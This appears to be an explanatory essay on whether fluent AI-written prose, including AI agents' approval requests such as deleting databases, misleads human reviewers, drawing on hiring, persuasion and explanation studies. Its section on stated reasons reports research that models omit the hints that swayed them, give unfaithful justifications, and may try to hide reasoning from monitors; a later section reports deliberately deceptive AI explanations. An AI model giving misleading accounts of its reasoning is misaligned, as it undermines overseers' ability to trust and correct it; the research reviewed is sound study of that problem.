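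Readers in such studies often don't know that a machine wrote the text. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, 94 percent of those who read machine-written messages thought people had written them, and they rated the writers as better informed than those who wrote the human messages. They may have been treating smooth writing as a sign of knowledge, a habit that works tolerably well for human writers. An approver knows that the request comes from an agent, and so at least has a reason to drop the habit.

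### Whether wrong answers look different

Grammar is a poor clue to errors in machine-written text because it is nearly always correct. Hedges, length and the amount of detail vary more, so they could in principle separate right answers from wrong ones.

Hedges are the most promising of these, but models don't use them reliably. When Zhou and colleagues asked models to express their confidence in words, an average of 47 percent of the confident answers were wrong. Those were 2024 models, and newer ones make fewer mistakes, but the finding shows that a confidently worded answer can still be wrong. Models do have some usable information about when they are likely to be wrong. Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, rewrote models' explanations so that the wording matched the probability the model gave its answer. People then became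 better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is direct evidence that wording can help readers judge an answer, but the researchers had to add the helpful wording themselves.

Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer even when the answer was no more accurate. Wu and Aji found that crowd workers also favoured longer answers.

A text full of facts and figures may be less reliable than a sparser one, at least when a model is trying to persuade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) covers conversations between 19 models and almost 77,000 people in Britain. The Decoder's *AI persuades best by overwhelming people with information* reports its main result, that models persuaded people most when they supplied a lot of information, not all of it true. GPT-4o's claims were accurate 62 percent of the time when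 it was told to persuade with information, compared with 78 percent otherwise. Detail doesn't prove that a request is false, but it gives an approver more claims to check.

Readers may still notice when a model is misleading them. In the experiment with paid persuaders, people became less likely over successive questions to follow a model instructed to deceive them, while they followed a truthful model as often as before. They may have recognised poor arguments rather than a deceptive style. Approvers more often face unintended errors, and a model may write differently when it makes those than when it is instructed to deceive.

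The third premise looks right for grammar and orderly structure. It is weaker for hedges, which already carry some information in human writing and could carry more in machine writing if developers trained models to use them accurately.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Smooth prose can also hide how a model reached its answer. The model generates its stated reasons by the same process as the answer, and neither next-word prediction nor preference training directly requires those reasons to match what caused the answer. Researchers call the reasons faithful when they do match.

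In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) planted cues that could sway a model's answer and checked whether its explanation mentioned them. In one version, they showed models a series of multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always (A), then asked a new one. In another, they suggested a wrong answer. The models often followed the cue, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 points, but their step-by-step explanations almost never mentioned it. The models instead gave ordinary-looking arguments for the wrong answer.

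Models have since learned to write out long reasoning before they answer. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave two such models hints, for example by placing the answer in the question's metadata. When a model switched to the hinted answer, probably because of the hint, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39 percent. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so apparent thoroughness was not a sign that a model had disclosed what influenced its answer.

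Models also leave out what influenced their answers when nobody has planted a hint in the prompt, though contradictions are much rarer than omissions. Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models pairs of questions such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Models sometimes gave the same answer to both, with a plausible argument each time. This happened in 13 percent of pairs for GPT-4o-mini, a small model, and in 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. Chen and colleagues had found that the same Claude model did not mention most of its hints, so a model can be almost perfectly consistent and still leave out what influenced it.

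Evidence also suggests that a model's written reasoning reveals more when the model needs it to solve the task. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons and colleagues (2025) found that models had trouble hiding their reasoning on tasks too hard to solve without writing it out. A model can decide to delete three old-looking files without writing out its reasoning, so the reasons in its request could easily have been added after the decision.

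As in the human experiments with switched photographs, the explanations sound normal but leave out a cause that the researchers know about. The people in those experiments, however, justified a choice they had never made. The models had given the answers they justified, which makes them closer to the people Nisbett and Wilson described, who gave plausible but mistaken reasons for things they had done.

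People in the photograph experiments also explained their choices afterwards, whereas a model writes its working before its answer, and the working can help to produce that answer. Working that doesn't mention a hint may still include steps that contributed to the answer. There is no good way yet to tell whether a model's account is sincere in the way a person's can be, so "confabulation" describes the mismatch between stated reasons and actual causes better than it describes a state of mind.

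For an approver, the most useful difference between an agent and a human colleague is that an engineer can run the agent again with one detail changed and no memory of its first decision. For example, if the engineer renames the three database copies in a test system and the agent no longer proposes to delete them, the names mattered, whatever the request said. The test would only show why the agent chose those copies, so the approver would still have to find out whether anyone needs them.

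## What happens to a quality signal when good prose costs nothing

Language models let people produce good prose with almost no effort. Economists have a theory about how this affects readers' judgements, and researchers have tested it on scientific papers and job applications from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In these studies, a person was still responsible for the text, even if a model wrote most of it. No one is responsible in this way for an AI agent's request to delete a database, so the findings only partly apply to such requests.

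### Why cost makes writing informative

The economist Michael Spence set out the theory of costly signalling in 1973. A signal, such as a degree or a careful letter, is evidence of a person's ability only if less able people find it so much harder to produce that they don't think it worth the trouble. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, give the example of a handwritten apology, which is a more credible sign of remorse than a text message because it takes more effort and is harder to fake.

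Suppose being thought good is worth $100 to a freelance programmer. Each page of a well-researched proposal costs a good programmer $20 in time and a weak one $50. If clients trust only proposals of two pages or more, a weak programmer would have to spend $100 to gain $100, so has no reason to write one. A good programmer spends $40 and comes out $60 ahead. Clients can then tell the two apart because, although either could write two pages, only the good programmer profits from doing so.

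Now suppose a writing tool cuts the cost of a page to $8 for the good programmer and $10 for the weak one. Two pages cost the weak programmer only $20, so clients can no longer use them to tell the two apart. Clients could insist on ten pages, which would cost the weak programmer $100 again, but the good one would have to spend $80 instead of $40. Using a more elaborate model, Vaccari (2026) shows in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* that AI help can leave able people worse off because they have to produce more to prove their ability, even if readers still learn who is able. If the tool made a page cost both programmers the same, clients could not tell them apart by the number of pages.

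Readers can't raise their standards for polish much, because a sentence without errors can't be made more correct. They need other evidence that a model can't easily supply, such as Vaccari's example of a supervised work trial.

An engineer who asks to delete some files probably isn't trying to signal anything with good grammar. The grammar can still indicate the quality of the proposal if haste or confusion harms both. It stops doing so once a tool corrects the writing but leaves the proposal unchanged.

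### A worked example of a lost cue

Suppose engineers submit 100 proposals, of which 80 are sound and 20 are weak. The prose is clumsy in 20 percent of the sound proposals and 60 percent of the weak ones.

| Prose | Sound | Weak | Chance that a proposal is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy | 16 | 12 | 43% |
| Polished | 64 | 8 | 11% |
| Polished by a model in every case | 80 | 20 | 20% |

If a language model polishes all 100 proposals and changes nothing else, a reader who hasn't adjusted will still assume that 11 percent of them are weak, and so will underestimate the risk by almost half.

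The reader also loses a way to decide what to check. By checking the 28 clumsy proposals, the reader used to find 12 of the 20 weak ones. Once every proposal is polished, the reader will find five or six on average by checking 28 at random, and would have to check 60 to find 12. These invented figures may well overstate how useful the old cue was, since they make clumsy prose three times as common in weak proposals as in sound ones.

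### Complex prose in scientific papers

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues looked for such a loss in science in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2025). They collected 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from three large archives, covering 2018 to mid-2024. To estimate which authors had used a language model, they compared the vocabulary of each abstract with that of abstracts from before 2023 and with that of GPT-3.5's rewrites of those older abstracts.

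They measured complexity with the Flesch Reading Ease score, its sign reversed so that longer sentences and words score higher. They measured quality by whether a preprint posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication in papers without signs of AI help, but a lower chance in papers with them. This was true in all three archives, and the AI-assisted papers were also more complex on average. Kusumegi and colleagues found the same reversal when they measured syllables per word, certain participle clauses and promotional language. They found it again in 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference, using reviewers' scores as the measure of quality.

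This is good evidence that a feature of writing can correlate with quality in human text but not in machine-assisted text. However, the feature was complexity as scored by a readability formula, which doesn't measure how easy the papers felt to read. The better human papers scored as harder to read, much as able students used longer words in the coursework study that Oppenheimer cites. A reviewer who trusted simple prose would have tended to favor weaker papers even before ChatGPT.

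Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. Their detector worked from abstracts and almost certainly missed authors who heavily edited the model's text. Authors chose whether to use a model, so those who did may have differed in other ways, such as being more rushed. The models studied also predated reasoning models.

Both measures of quality also depend on reviewers' opinions. If reviewers disliked prose that sounded machine-written, they may have marked such papers down regardless of how good the research was. Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex machine-written language often hides weak science, but reviewers' tastes could explain part of the reversal.

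Complexity may also show how much of an AI-assisted paper the model wrote. An author who left all the writing to the model would probably produce more complex prose than one who asked it to fix a few sentences, and may also have put less work into the research. Complexity can't show this difference in an agent's requests, because the model writes all of them. An approver should therefore expect polish to become uninformative, but has less reason to expect it to become a bad sign.

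### Job applications before and after ChatGPT

Job applications allow a better test because researchers can see how hired applicants performed. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 small coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where employers hire people for one-off tasks. Each applicant names a price and writes a short proposal. The researchers had a language model score the proposals from 0 to 18, mostly for how closely they were tailored to the job, with less weight on grammar, professional tone, and relevant skills and experience.

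The table compares the period before ChatGPT with the spring and summer of 2024. By then the website had its own tool for writing proposals, and employers couldn't see who had used it.

| | Before ChatGPT | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Standard deviation of scores | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| Price cut that would help an applicant as much as a score one standard deviation higher | $25.67 | $14.85 |
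| Rise in the chance of a five-star result for each extra point, among people hired | 1.7 percentage points | about 0 |

Before ChatGPT, tailoring seems to have been informative because it took effort. When the same person spent longer on an application, the proposal was usually more tailored, and people who spent longer were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. The effort averaged only about a minute and a half, so even a simple tool could replace it. Among proposals written with the website's tool, those that took longer were less tailored.

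The proposals' scores varied more in 2024 than before, but the variation no longer helped employers predict who would do a good job. A cue can also lose its value when a model makes every proposal equally polished, as in the worked example.

Galdin and Silbert then built a model of the market and simulated what would happen if employers could learn nothing from written proposals. Employers hired people in the top fifth of ability 19 percent less often and people in the bottom fifth 14 percent more often. The simulated employers knew the proposals were useless, so these changes come from lost information, not misplaced trust. The overall economic loss was only about 1 percent, partly because the less able workers they hired also tended to have lower costs.

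These results are more about tailoring than polish. Galdin and Silbert separated the criteria for tailoring from a set that included grammar and tone, and found that employers before ChatGPT put a high value on tailoring but no reliable value on the other set. This is evidence against the argument's first premise, that readers treat polish as a sign of quality, at least for employers who spend their own money and can see an applicant's price and record.

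For an approver, the closest equivalent to tailoring is specific detail about the system. An engineer who mentioned the 30 days without reads had probably opened the access log. An agent that mentions them may have opened it too, or may be repeating a figure from an old ticket. Detail is therefore weaker evidence that someone checked, and this loss could matter more to an approver than losing the occasional warning from bad grammar.

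### What employers looked at instead

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, used 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs to study the launch of the website's writing tool in April 2023. They measured tailoring by how many distinctive words a cover letter shared with the job description. Only people on certain paid plans could use the tool, so the researchers could compare them with people who couldn't.

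Using the tool raised tailoring by about 1.3 standard deviations. Access to it improved tailoring most among people who had written the least tailored letters, which narrowed the gap between applicants, as costly signalling theory would suggest. After the tool launched, the link between tailoring and callbacks (private messages from an employer) fell by 52 percent. The researchers found no robust evidence that access to the tool brought people more callbacks.

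The link fell by 70 percent for letters written with the tool and by 36 percent for the rest. Employers may therefore have recognised some of the machine-written letters, but they also gave less credit to people who hadn't used the tool. Some of those people may have used GPT-4, which OpenAI had released a month earlier.

Employers also relied more on applicants' past work. The link between reputation scores and callbacks grew by 22 percent. Cui and colleagues found no change in wages or in the total numbers of hires and completed jobs. Past work may have adequately replaced the letters, although totals like these can't show whether employers hired the right people.

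The Tuck School of Business's *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* reports other substitutes Galdin suggests, including live tests and hiring someone for the first 10 percent of a job before committing to the rest. An approver could similarly take the three database copies offline for a month before allowing the agent to delete them.

### An experiment with cover letters

People on Freelancer.com chose whether to use AI, but Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues assigned access to it at random in *Labor Market Signals*. They recruited 137 job-seeking students at two Dutch universities and gave them an hour to write a cover letter to one of four large companies. Half could use ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) after a short lesson on prompting. Two recruiters from the company graded each letter without knowing that the experiment had two groups.

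Access to ChatGPT raised the letters' grades by 0.22 standard deviations, though with so few students this result is only weakly significant. Letters near the bottom gained the most, at 0.32 standard deviations. The openings and closings improved most. Recruiters were no more likely to want to interview the applicant, probably because they cared most about the applicant's motivation and the letter's clarity, neither of which reliably improved.

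ChatGPT reduced the rate of grammatical errors in the letters by 39 percent, but it also used longer words, and the average Flesch readability score fell from 36 to about 31.5, which means the letters became harder to read. Recruiters' ratings of layout and clarity hardly changed, perhaps because the better grammar and the lower readability offset each other.

Correcting mistakes can also make a text more informative by making the author's meaning clearer. Abbas Nejad and colleagues contrast their results with an earlier experiment by Wiles and colleagues on a writing assistant that only suggested corrections to people's own text. That assistant reduced errors and made the writing more readable. According to Cui and colleagues, it also helped people find work without making their employers less satisfied. If clumsy prose had been a valuable warning, hiding it should have left more employers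 disappointed. Employers may have been able to learn little from bad grammar in those applications, which would fit with how weak the evidence is that clumsy writers are less competent.

### Whether readers adjust

Employers on Freelancer.com adjusted somewhat to the change and found a partial substitute, whereas the argument's fourth premise is that readers do neither. They adjusted within a month of the tool's launch, and those who had hired through the site before adjusted more. The link between tailoring and callbacks fell by 51 percent for these returning employers and by 29 percent for newer ones.

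Most of these employers hired too rarely to learn from the results. They probably worked out what had happened from news about AI, or from suddenly receiving so many well-tailored letters. In laboratory experiments, people learned to distrust easy-to-process statements after researchers trained them with feedback, but these employers changed their behaviour without such feedback. An approver may therefore be able to adjust without finding out which approvals were mistakes.

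Employers seem to have adjusted only partly, however. In Galdin and Silbert's data, a more tailored proposal was still worth $14.85 to an applicant more than a year after ChatGPT appeared, although tailoring no longer predicted good work. Employers may still have been treating tailoring as a sign of quality out of habit, or they may simply have enjoyed dealing with someone who seemed to have read their advertisement.

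People reading ordinary messages seem not to adjust at all. Zhu and Molnar asked 647 Americans to imagine receiving an email in one of four situations, some at work and some in private life. They told some participants that the sender had written it, some that AI had, and some that it could be either, and they told the rest nothing about who wrote it. Participants then gave their impressions of the sender.

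If a reader thinks there is a probability p that AI wrote a message, a reasonable overall impression would be

p × (impression if AI wrote it) + (1 − p) × (impression if the sender wrote it).

In an article for The Conversation, Molnar describes two experiments, with more than 1,300 participants in all, on how people judge someone who sends a message that AI may have written. Participants thought much less of senders who they knew had used AI. But those who had heard nothing about the message's origin judged the sender almost exactly as if they knew the sender had written it. Even participants who knew that AI might have written it were too generous. Yet 46 percent of the participants had used AI to write messages themselves in the previous two weeks, and frequent users of AI were no more suspicious than others.

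Unlike these readers, employers adjusted, perhaps because they compare dozens of applications and lose money if they choose badly. The participants in the experiments judged an imaginary email and had nothing to lose. An approver is more like the employers in this respect, and should also know that the author is a machine.

### What readers do when they know

When people know that AI wrote a text, their view of its author changes more reliably than their response to its content. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), which studies suspicion in online book reviews, summarises 13 experiments with more than 3,000 people in which disclosing the use of AI reduced trust. The evidence on persuasion is more mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes one experiment in which people considered an AI adviser less competent but were just as willing to use its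 advice. In another, people found arguments less persuasive when they were labelled as AI-written.

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), by Isabel Gallegos and colleagues, reports a large experiment on machine-written arguments about policies such as paying college athletes. The arguments moved readers' opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. Their persuasiveness did not differ reliably whether they were labeled as written by an AI, labeled as written by a human expert or left unlabeled, although more than 90 percent of those who saw a label believed it. Labels also didn't affect how accurate people thought the arguments were.

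Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing*, notes that the label described an AI trained as a policy expert, and that the researchers had corrected errors in the messages. Readers may therefore have been right to ignore the label. A test of whether labels help people judge a text would need to include some bad arguments.

In an experiment reported in *Can you tell I used ChatGPT?*, Karabelnicoff and Madsen analysed the answers of 232 office workers, each of whom read four email exchanges in which one employee advised another. The advice came with strong or weak evidence, from a reliable or an unreliable colleague. People had written all the emails, but half the participants saw "Edited by ChatGPT" in the sign-off. Before and after reading each exchange, participants estimated how likely the recipient was to follow the advice.

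The note made the emails about 7 points less persuasive on a 100-point scale, while strong evidence added about 19 points and a reliable colleague about 21. The note didn't reliably change either of those effects. In signal detection terms, it made readers more reluctant to say yes (a higher c) but probably no better or worse at telling good advice from bad (the same d′).

The result is somewhat reassuring because readers who distrusted the editing still paid attention to the evidence. However, the participants were predicting what someone else would do, and they may have acted differently themselves.

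Knowing who had AI help is more useful when only some writers had it. In a second experiment, Abbas Nejad and colleagues had 401 recruiters judge some of the students' letters. Recruiters who knew only that some students had used ChatGPT couldn't identify those students better than chance. Recruiters who knew which letters had AI help gave similar ratings overall, but they rated the best unaided letters more highly and were more likely to invite their writers to the next stage. Good unaided writing regained some of its value because recruiters knew it had taken effort.

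Readers seldom know whether AI helped write a text, because disclosing AI help is still not common practice, according to *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026). Knowing would make no difference for an agent's requests, since a model writes them all.

### Whether polish becomes a sign of low effort

Readers might even start to treat polish as a bad sign. When participants in Zhu and Molnar's research knew that AI had written a message, they called the sender lazy and insincere. If people come to associate a certain smooth style with AI, they could think the same of anyone who writes that way.

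Something similar may already happen when people only suspect that a writer used AI. In *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman, 2024), people evaluated press releases by fictional freelance writers. Those who suspected a writer of using AI rated the writing lower and were less willing to hire the writer. However, they may sometimes have suspected AI because they already thought the writing was poor.

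The suspicion is also often wrong. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (2022), participants guessed whether a person or an AI had written short self-descriptions, such as those on dating and job sites. They were right 50 to 52 percent of the time, and offering them money for correct answers hardly helped. Some thought grammatical mistakes were a sign of a poor AI, while others thought they suggested a human author. The AI models in the study are old now, and readers have since had much more practice. The sharper fall in the value of tool-written letters on Freelancer.com may reflect that practice.

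Polish is a bad sign only if weak proposals are polished more often than sound ones. In the worked example, engineers polished 80 percent of their sound proposals and 40 percent of their weak ones without help. Suppose that some engineers then use a model to polish their proposals, and that whether they do so doesn't depend on how well they write. Even if nobody with a sound proposal used the model, more than two thirds of those with weak proposals would have to use it before polish became a bad sign.

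If 90 percent of people writing weak proposals and 10 percent of those writing sound ones used a model to polish their prose, 22 percent of polished proposals would be weak, compared with 8 percent of clumsy ones. Clumsy prose would then be a sign of quality, but probably not for long, because anyone could fake it by asking a model to add a few mistakes.

### Who gains when clumsy prose stops counting

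The old cue was unfair to people who wrote sound proposals clumsily. The worked example had 16 such proposals, and a reader would have given each a 43 percent chance of being weak.

People who write in a second language probably suffered much of this harm. Suppose some engineers are as competent as the rest, so that 80 percent of their proposals are sound, but they write 60 percent of their proposals clumsily, whether sound or weak. A reader who applies the usual rule will give one of their clumsy proposals a 43 percent chance of being weak, when the true figure is 20 percent. If a model polishes their writing, readers stop making that mistake and lose no information, because these engineers' prose was unrelated to the quality of their proposals.

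There is some evidence that language models help scientists who find it hard to write in English. Kusumegi and colleagues estimated that, after they began using language models, scientists with Asian names at Asian institutions posted 43 to 89 percent more papers, depending on the archive, while those with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries posted 24 to 46 percent more. Names and institutions are only a rough guide to someone's first language, and more papers aren't necessarily better ones. But the pattern is what one would expect if writing in English had held some scientists back.

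The signals readers use instead of prose quality may have their own problems. Employers who rely on reputation favour people who already have one, which makes it harder for newcomers to get started. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that journal editors will similarly pay more attention to famous names and institutions. Kadoma and colleagues found some evidence that people are more likely to suspect writers presented as foreign of using AI, but didn't find that this led to lower ratings or fewer hiring recommendations for those writers.

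Marking down requests for poor grammar might harm an agent's human colleagues, though not the agent itself. An approver who reads an agent's smooth requests all day may find a request from an engineer writing in a second language harder to read than before, and trust it less, even if that engineer is the only one who has checked whether the finance department still uses copy 2.

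## Whether AI explanations make people accept wrong answers

The argument's fourth premise is that reviewers neither adjust to machine-written prose nor find another warning sign to replace clumsy writing. Employers on Freelancer.com partly did both, but researchers couldn't tell which of the rejected applicants would have done better. Questions with known answers allow a stricter test. Researchers show people an AI system's answers, with or without explanations, and count how often people accept the right ones and the wrong ones.

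Some researchers recommend making AI explanations as smooth as possible. Cedro and Martens, for instance, treat fluency as a design principle because people understand a flowing narrative more easily than a list of factors. That is probably true, but people can also easily understand a wrong explanation and believe it.

Most of these experiments compare a machine-written explanation with no explanation, so they can't show whether a clumsier one written by a person would have been more useful.

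### Right and wrong answers to exam problems

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested explanations on high-school graduates, using maths, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem, so they couldn't easily check the answers. Each saw eight answers from DeepSeek's R1 model, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly.

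Palod and colleagues assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the answers. Another also saw R1's reasoning trace, the working it writes out before answering, and a third saw a summary of the trace. A fourth saw a one-sided explanation, in which a different model argued that the answer was right. The last group saw a two-sided explanation, with arguments for and against the answer. The table gives the share of answers each group accepted, and the d′ and c calculated from those shares.

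| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

For the one-sided explanation, for example, z(0.740) is 0.64 and z(0.580) is 0.20, so d′ is 0.44.

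In Palod and colleagues' study, one-sided explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 13.6 points and of wrong answers by only 3.8. Traces raised acceptance of right answers by 14.6 points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones. Both groups were better at telling right answers from wrong ones than people who saw only the answer. Palod and colleagues call traces and one-sided explanations "persuasive but not informative", but these figures don't fit well with "not informative".

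Palod and colleagues' main measure, "false trust", is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. This share was 47.3 percent for bare answers, 43.9 percent with one-sided explanations, 41.9 percent with traces and 40.9 percent with two-sided explanations. Yet they state that traces and one-sided explanations increased false trust and only two-sided explanations reduced it. They attribute the high figure for bare answers to participants' limited knowledge. But they assigned people to groups at random, so the other groups presumably knew no more. If those groups did better, the explanations probably helped.

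The groups may also differ only by chance, because each percentage comes from about 100 judgements. The standard error of d′, which is the typical size of its chance error, is roughly the square root of

H(1 − H) ÷ [n × φ(z(H))²] + F(1 − F) ÷ [n × φ(z(F))²],

where n is the number of judgements behind each rate and φ is the height of the normal curve. With n at 100, this is about 0.18 for each group, and so about 0.26 for the difference between two groups. The largest difference from the answer-only group is 0.42, or 1.6 standard errors, and researchers usually look for about 2. The true uncertainty is probably greater, since the formula treats all the judgements as independent, although each person made eight of them and everyone saw four of the same problems.

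An experiment of this size would miss a true difference in d′ smaller than about 0.5 more than half the time. So it can't show that explanations improve discrimination, and it doesn't support the view that they leave it unchanged or make it worse. The increases in acceptance of right answers are just large enough to be unlikely by chance.

### Larger experiments

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered hard factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. They had help from an invented AI system called Theta, which was right half the time. Theta's answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither, and each participant saw every combination. In this table, accepting an answer means giving the same answer as Theta.

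| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

A negative d′ means people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people in a pilot study had gotten wrong, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible.

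Without sources, explanations clearly made people readier to agree, with c falling by about three standard errors. The 0.17 rise in d′ is only about one standard error, so it could easily be chance. Combining the two experiments, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a rise in d′ of about 0.2 for one-sided explanations, with a 95 percent interval from roughly −0.07 to 0.46. This estimate is rough because the tasks were quite different. Still, these explanations are unlikely to have made people much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones than they would have been with the answer alone.

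Part of the rise in agreement may have come from the contrast between explained and unexplained answers. Twenty-eight of Kim and colleagues' participants wrote that they had gone against Theta's answer when it came without an explanation. An approver whose agent explains every request doesn't see that contrast.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results. Its 320 participants predicted whether a student would pass a course, or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right about 70 percent of the time. Three quarters also saw GPT-4o's explanation, in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

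The four groups were about equally accurate (p = 0.44), but they differed in how often they followed the prediction (p = 0.03). The only reliable difference was that people followed the prediction more often with a neutral explanation than with none.

If GPT-4o was usually right, why didn't following it more often make people more accurate? With p as the share of predictions that are right, a person's accuracy is

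pH + (1 − p)(1 − F).

When p is 0.7, raising both H and F by 5 points should raise accuracy by 2 points. For accuracy to stay the same, F would have to rise 2.3 times as much as H. In an exploratory analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that explanations raised people's reliance on wrong predictions as much as on right ones, and in some cases more. That suggests people became somewhat worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones, but an accuracy gain of a point or two would also have been hard to detect.

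They also counted how many people were more accurate than GPT-4o. About 30 percent managed this with the prediction alone and 31 percent with a neutral explanation, compared with 22.5 and 24 percent in the two persuasive groups, but that difference wasn't reliable either.

The explanations may have been less useful here because participants had already seen the facts in them. GPT-4o's neutral explanation for one student cited few absences and no failed classes, which were both in the table. By contrast, an explanation for the exam problems or Theta's questions could supply a step or a figure that the reader lacked. By the same reasoning, a request that only repeats what is on an approver's screen may make approval more likely without making it better informed.

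Marusich and colleagues told participants after every choice whether they had been right, feedback that approvers seldom get. The explanations still increased reliance, although 26 choices, including practice, may have been too few for people to learn from.

### How good the wrong explanations seemed

Kim and colleagues asked participants to rate how well each response justified its answer, from 1 to 7. Explanations of right answers averaged 5.52 and explanations of wrong answers 5.51. When the responses also had sources, the averages were 5.99 for right answers and 5.44 for wrong ones. So without sources, people's impression of how good a justification was gave almost no indication of whether the answer was right.

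Palod and colleagues asked participants whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. People who saw traces accepted 86.7 percent of the answers when they said yes, and 35.6 percent when they said no. But finding a trace helpful was only weak evidence that the answer was right. The published percentages imply that participants found the trace helpful for about 62 percent of right answers and 51 percent of wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.2. If people relied on a trace's apparent helpfulness to judge the answer, they gave it far more weight than it deserved. However, they rated helpfulness after judging the answer, so they may have called a trace helpful because they had already accepted its conclusion.

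Participants found the one-sided explanations helpful most often, saying in 83 percent of responses that these helped them understand how R1 had reached its answer, compared with 56.5 percent for the traces. But a different model had written the explanations afterwards from only the problem and R1's answer, so they couldn't be based on how R1 had reached it. Kim and colleagues saw the same tendency when they had 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT. Many took its explanations as at least a partial account of how it had arrived at its answers, but three who knew a lot about language models firmly rejected this.

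Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations raised people's confidence in answers. The models had produced their answers before the explanations, so the extra length couldn't make an answer more likely to be right. People also overestimated how often the models were right when they read the models' ordinary explanations.

### Explanations that argue for falsehoods

The wrong answers discussed so far were mostly ones that a model might give by mistake. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) deliberately used GPT-3 to generate arguments for false conclusions. They asked 589 people to rate news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), before and after seeing an AI system's verdict. Some participants saw only a label, "This is true" or "This is false", and the others also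 saw a reason. The verdict was wrong about half the time.

A wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and a deceptive explanation added another 0.32. For true headlines, a wrong label lowered belief by 1.72 points, and the explanation lowered it by a further 0.72. The label accounted for about 70 percent of the total change in each case, and the quality of the prose can't explain that share.

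Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. Danry and colleagues suggest this may be because falsehoods are more novel or emotional. Another possibility is that many participants already doubted the false headlines and believed the true ones, so honest explanations had less to change. The two kinds of explanation did not differ reliably in length or reading level, so those factors probably don't explain the difference.

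*Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, also covers about 600 people who judged trivia. Wrong labels misled them too, but adding an explanation made no reliable difference. They generally knew little about the trivia and may have been willing to accept the system's labels without an explanation.

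People who said they knew more about a false headline believed it slightly more after a deceptive explanation. However, they rated their own knowledge, and nobody tested it.

A 1978 study by the psychologist Ellen Langer and others, cited by Danry and colleagues, found that people were more likely to comply with a request if it came with a reason, even a trivial one. People might likewise be more likely to let an AI agent delete a database if the agent gives a reason, even a weak one.

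### What helped people notice errors

Links to sources produced the clearest improvement. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, adding links to answers that had no explanation raised d′ from −0.33 to 0.15, a difference of about three standard errors. People accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones, so the links did more than make them cautious.

Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a source link, though. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked answered correctly 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for people who didn't. Those who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. People were slightly less likely to click when there was an explanation, although this difference could be due to chance.

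The sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Kim and colleagues warn that false or broken links might make a wrong answer look better supported. An approver would similarly have to open a link to the access log to benefit from it.

People also agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself (69.7 percent) than when it was consistent (83.3 percent). Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, while none of those for right answers did. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Kim and colleagues hadn't planned the contradictions, so people may have found those three questions easier for other reasons.

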